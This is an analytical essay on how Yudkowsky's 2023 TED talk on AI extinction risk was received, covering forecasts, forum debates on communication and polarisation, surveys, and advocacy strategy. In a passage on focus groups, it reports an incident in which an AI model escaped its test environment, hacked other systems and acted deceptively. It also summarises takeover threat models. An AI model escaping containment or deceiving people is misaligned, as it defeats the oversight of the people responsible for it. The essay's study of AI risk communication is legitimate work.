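In April 2024, as the next TED conference opened, Marcus reviewed how well the session's talks had held up. He concluded that events had supported neither the optimists nor the pessimist, and that the "realists", Choi and himself, had been the best calibrated. AI image generators still had trouble with the alphabet, and Khan's AI tutor made mistakes in basic maths. Reviewers had also panned the Humane AI pin, a wearable assistant shown at the 2023 conference. On Yudkowsky's warning, Marcus noted that AI had not killed everyone "so far". He did not think the world was any closer than a year earlier to a machine with "the wherewithal or the motivation" to do it, but added that this did not guarantee safety in the future.

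The talks Marcus was judging included his own, and his case relied heavily on the faults of the AI products then on sale. Those faults turned out to be a poor guide to how capable AI would become. By late 2026, AI models were far better at mathematics and programming than the ones he was judging.

Yudkowsky's argument requires AI to surpass people intellectually, and AI has come much closer to doing so since 2023. Marcus's verdict on that part of the forecast was premature, although skill at mathematics and programming is not the same as the means to kill everyone.

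Humanity's survival so far is almost no evidence against the prediction of extinction. The prediction is that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. No superintelligence exists yet, so humanity would almost certainly have survived this danger so far whether or not the prediction is true. Marcus left out the condition that a superintelligence is built, as Leberecht did, when he summarised the warning as saying that AI would "inevitably" kill everyone. MIRI includes it, predicting an unprecedented catastrophe "if smarter-than-human AI is developed this decade".

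MIRI also says it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, a forecast that can be checked as time passes. Rapid progress since the talk supports that forecast, but it supports D much less, because many people who expected AI to improve quickly never thought it would kill them.

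## How commentators judged the talk as communication

Marcus reviewed the talk as a forecast. Readers of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started, cared more about how outsiders would receive it. Many of these readers already shared his fears, and in the comments under bayesed's link to the leaked video they argued about whether he was the right person to voice them.

### Improve or step aside

The harshest critic in the thread said they loved Yudkowsky and had entered the field because of him. The critic called the talk much better than any of his other speaking appearances and "still terrible". The critic mistook it for a TEDx talk and thought it might be the worst of them, since TEDx speakers with little to say usually at least say it well. The critic did not accept the short notice as an excuse. The critic argued that speaking to the public takes different skills from speaking to people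 who already agree with you, and that Yudkowsky should either learn them quickly or step aside for someone who had them. The critic had been afraid to say this on LessWrong.

The critic attributed the improvement to the short format and to TED's editing and coaching. Yudkowsky was invited only four days before the talk, so there can't have been much coaching. The format is a more plausible reason, because he could read his prepared text before anyone questioned him, and Anderson then asked only four questions.

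The viewer who had credited the ovation to Yudkowsky's sincerity also defended his lack of polish, arguing that Yudkowsky resembled the familiar scientist warning of disaster, whom nobody expects to speak well. The viewer thought a more practised speaker could make the ideas seem more respectable, but would also look like someone with something to gain and might have to fake some awkwardness to win the same trust. The viewer wanted the movement to put forward both skilled communicators and unpolished experts.

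The critic called this an excellent point and withdrew part of the criticism. Yudkowsky had sounded condescending in every other presentation the critic had seen, but not in this one, and the critic thought condescension was what set people against each other. The critic suggested that he might need no more training for short talks, only for conversations. This concedes a lot, because if condescension does the damage, the complaint applies to his interviews and not to the talk.

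### The polarisation charge

The critic mainly feared that Yudkowsky made people want to disagree with him. They would then look for counterarguments, find them, and settle into a camp opposed to AI safety, and the critic thought there was no time to win them back.

Another commenter disagreed, saying that Yudkowsky avoided polarising statements without hiding what he thought, whereas Geoffrey Hinton made remarks that clearly signalled a political side. The commenter also asked what the critic was comparing Yudkowsky with. The critic replied that the worry was about camps forming over AI development, not about party politics. The critic had heard other commentators repeatedly bring up Yudkowsky's statements, apparently with strong negative feelings, but had not heard them treat Hinton, Stephen Hawking or the physicist Max Tegmark that way. The critic thought this was because those three made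 the case in more general and less strident terms, but admitted that Yudkowsky might draw more hostility simply because he was the loudest.

This comparison can't separate Yudkowsky's manner from his proposals. He had just written in TIME that countries should be willing to bomb datacentres, and people angered by that might have been just as angry if a charming speaker had proposed it. The critic also relied on remarks that one person happened to hear. Most were presumably about the article and the podcasts, because few people outside the conference had seen the talk.

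*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a LessWrong post, argues more broadly that presenting detailed arguments forcefully doesn't win the public over. Its example is climate change, where half of the public became substantially more sceptical even as the evidence and expert opinion converged. But the research it cites is about a split between political parties, and voters who followed their party's politicians into scepticism weren't necessarily reacting to anyone's tone.

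One commenter in the thread on the talk wanted to encourage polarisation. The commenter argued that people would defend AI safety by reflex if it became a tribal identity, and that this might delay the technology for long enough. The critic replied that governments would be unlikely to regulate if half the experts thought regulation was a terrible idea, and that some companies might speed up just to spite the "irritating doomers".

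The argument was still going on years later. *You're an AI expert, not an influencer* advised people in the field on how to avoid polarising the public. In response, a reader pointed to ControlAI, a campaign group that talks openly about extinction and had persuaded more than 100 British politicians to sign a statement on the risk. So a blunt message doesn't always drive politicians away, but signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than supporting the ban Yudkowsky wanted.

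### What a newcomer would have missed

One viewer thought Yudkowsky had spent so long talking to people who knew his arguments that he had lost touch with what the public knew. This viewer could fill in the steps the talk skipped, but thought the gaps left the audience doubtful. Anderson's questions support the complaint. He asked how an AI could get out of the internet and why it would want to harm anyone, which newcomers need to understand before the rest of the argument makes sense.

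Yudkowsky's reply to the second question was also hard to follow because he didn't explain the technical terms "convergently implied" (used for behaviour that many different goals lead to) and "gradient descent" (the method of adjusting a model's numbers during training).

Another viewer wanted to retire the phrases "squiggle maximizer" and "paperclip maximizer" because they make the danger sound like a joke. Yudkowsky used neither on stage, but his molecular squiggles are a similar example. The viewer suggested giving the imaginary AI a goal that people value, but that would weaken the point that an AI might pursue something worthless. The silliness may also help people remember the point. *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025), a TED AI Show episode by the Vox journalist Julia Longoria, describes the paperclip story as intentionally absurd. In the story, an AI told to make paperclips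 turns the whole galaxy into them. When Longoria asked someone at a gathering of LessWrong readers whether the story had helped convince them of the danger, they answered, "Yes, definitely."

The same viewer found the nanotechnology too much like science fiction. Yudkowsky's last example for Anderson was an artificial red blood cell, built around tiny sapphire vessels, that could hold a hundred times as much oxygen as a natural one. He used it to show how much biology could be improved, but it did not explain how an AI might kill people. The viewer would instead have used sabotage of nuclear facilities, automated trading that wrecks the economy and leads to nuclear war, engineered viruses, or blackmail of important people.

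Yudkowsky did mention an engineered virus. He also had a reason to avoid familiar dangers, since he was arguing that a superintelligence would do something people could not foresee. The viewer who complained about the leaps also wanted more specific examples, but conceded that the audience might then have fixated on whether it could disprove one scenario.

A 2023 experiment, reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, gives some support to those who wanted a clearer picture. Researchers used ChatGPT to draft short stories about AI risk, kept their length and tone the same, and showed them to members of the public. They concluded that what behavioural economists know about communicating risk seems to apply to AI. They also warned that vividness can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done for nuclear power. Yudkowsky's prepared talk contained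 no such story. Its most concrete picture was the chess game, which was praised by the commentator who objected to squiggles and nanotechnology. Most people know how easily they lose to a computer, so the example also helps them imagine facing something much smarter.

Viewers disagreed most about Yudkowsky's tone. The viewer who noticed the leaps also heard "hysteric vibes", and thought that eye contact, a slow, deep voice and an air of calm or grief would have given him more authority. He read from a phone, which would have made eye contact harder. This viewer thought the panic was justified, but compared him to the scientist in the film *Don't Look Up* who shouts on a talk show that everyone is going to die and loses the audience. Another viewer thought his more serious tone was a great improvement. A third, who had written a book to help teachers use ChatGPT, thought he was at his best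 when he sounded sincerely angry, but that he was too close to despair to reach newcomers. This commenter preferred to give talks on AI in education and end each one with a few words about the risks.

The talk also gave ordinary viewers nothing to do. Everything Yudkowsky asked for in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* was a job for governments, from tracking GPU sales to risking a war. He didn't suggest joining a group or writing to a politician. This follows from his view that only states could stop AI, but voters in a democracy have some influence over what the state does.

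### Does the message breed despair?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, have argued that predictions of doom are themselves harmful. According to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, they were reacting to posts from the online chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, in which members described months of grief and trouble sleeping and eating. Neither was responding to the TED talk. LeCun wrote that pessimists "just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate", while others would look for solutions. Chollet had heard from people who no longer saved for retirement because they expected AI to kill them within 10 to 20 years.

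The posts are good evidence that the message can cause distress, but not that it makes people give up, because the people who wrote them had joined a campaign. LeCun himself complained that a small number of radicals had great influence on policymakers. Pessimists aren't the only ones who abandon their plans, since Chollet had also met people who had stopped saving because they expected AI to bring a paradise.

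People who take the risk seriously have made a similar objection. One commenter on *A request to keep pessimistic AI posts actionable* wrote that despair and resignation are probably the least useful emotions to stir up, because people who feel them tend to wait passively for the disaster. The TED talk is open to this criticism because Yudkowsky told the audience he expected everyone to die and offered only the hope that humanity would decide otherwise.

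### Tests of similar messages

No survey or randomised test of the TED talk itself has turned up. The closest is a test of Yudkowsky's TIME article, run in April 2023, the same month as the talk, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about existential risks. It showed 350 Americans seven news items about AI, including the article, with 50 people assigned to each item. Before and after, participants listed three events that might cause human extinction within a century, estimated the chance that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The Observatory counted people as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it up.

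| Item | Share more aware | Rise in mean estimate of extinction | Rise in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's article in TIME | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Gary Marcus on CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, on CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| The Economist, on how to stop AI "going rogue" | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News article on Geoffrey Hinton | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

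Yudkowsky's article, which had caused much anger, worked about as well on these readers as Marcus's much milder case for a six-month pause. With 50 people per item, the differences among the highest-scoring items mean little. The survey also had no control group, and people who have just read about AI causing extinction are likely to mention it when asked a minute later. An earlier round of the Observatory's surveys, with 500 American and Dutch participants, found videos somewhat more effective than articles, which is mildly encouraging for a recorded talk.

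These averages don't settle the polarisation question, because the mean can rise even if some readers become firmly hostile. In the comments on *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a reader trained in cognitive psychology suggested extending the surveys to look for this. Another LessWrong commenter disliked the measure and did not want to count success in people with "a new nightmare to stress them out". One of the people behind the surveys replied that the public has a right to know, and said they had never met anyone who wished they hadn't heard about climate change in the 1990s.

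An event at Harvard in March 2026 looked more like the TED talk. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and the rest did not change it.

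Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered them. So the argument can sway people who don't already know it, at least when someone has time to explain it and a host raises the obvious objections. But these people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no control group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. The results also can't show how they would have responded to Yudkowsky.

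Persuading people that a danger is real doesn't necessarily get them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans what kind of message would do most to get them to act, for instance by adding their name to a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages, drawn from a set of 18 on six themes. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall.

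Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They mention swarms of nanomachines as an example, much as the LessWrong viewer had, and expect most of the public to dismiss a message as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But their experiment only ranks short messages against one another, so the message that came last may still have moved some people. Reading a sentence in a survey is also very different from watching a speaker who plainly believes what he is saying.

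Later focus groups suggest that a real incident persuades people of AI risk more than warnings from industry leaders do, but Yudkowsky had no such incident to cite in 2023. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on conservative and liberal men and women. The first script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which were fairly convincing to the liberals but not to the conservatives. The second replaced them with a real incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this change had a "sizable persuasive effect", making risks that had sounded like scaremongering seem plausible.

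Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the incident, and only then raising catastrophe and regulation. Yudkowsky had skipped the first step, and nothing like the incident had happened yet. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement, a result that would have suited Yudkowsky. The groups were small, however, and nobody asked them about enforcing an agreement by airstrike.

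### The talk after the 2025 book

After Yudkowsky and Soares made their case in a 272-page book, the talk became useful as a short introduction. The organiser of one discussion group suggested preparing with the ten-minute TED video, a 100-minute interview with Soares, or the book. But one of the talk's first viewers had warned that it was a poor choice for newcomers to the subject, and preferred Yudkowsky's long interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman or a good animated explainer.

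The question of who should speak for MIRI came up again when it later published a communications strategy built around the call to "shut it all down". One commenter worried that Yudkowsky, and perhaps Soares, would polarise people, and wanted MIRI to use another staff member. The commenter's reasoning also applies to the surveys. If one government's refusal can wreck a worldwide ban, reaching the people who are least afraid matters more than raising the average level of fear. By that standard, a speaker who greatly alarms half the audience and loses the rest could do worse than one who slightly worries everyone.

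The TED AI Show, one of TED's own podcasts, carried a gloomier account in April 2025. According to Longoria's episode, Yudkowsky's ideas reached powerful people, including Musk and Altman, but they heard that superintelligence would be enormously powerful and set out to build it. That happened years before the TED talk, so his delivery on stage can't have caused it. Like Anderson, Longoria had difficulty getting a concrete account of how AI might kill everyone. When pressed for one, Yudkowsky's admirers answered with more thought experiments, such as a 21st-century army fighting an 11th-century one. Yudkowsky told Longoria, "I did not get the thing I wanted," and said that he had been trying to stop things from going terribly and that they were going terribly.

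Other campaigners have since looked for different presenters. In 2023 one LessWrong commenter thought of emailing popular science educators on YouTube, and by 2026 groups were paying them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety advocates had turned to video creators after a decade of trying to persuade elite institutions. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration reached 1.6 million and an episode of SciShow that it sponsored reached 1.8 million. An established presenter can clearly add many viewers, but view counts don't measure how many of them changed their minds. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that even the successful channels rarely end by asking viewers to take political action, a fault they share with the TED talk.

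Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* was written after a violent attack that opponents of AI celebrated and people in AI safety condemned. The article argues that such violence may have been foreseeable once a small technical community had raised the alarm without first building a broad coalition to channel people's fear and anger into politics. Yudkowsky had told the TED audience that individual violence would not work, but he had not suggested anything else for frightened people to do.
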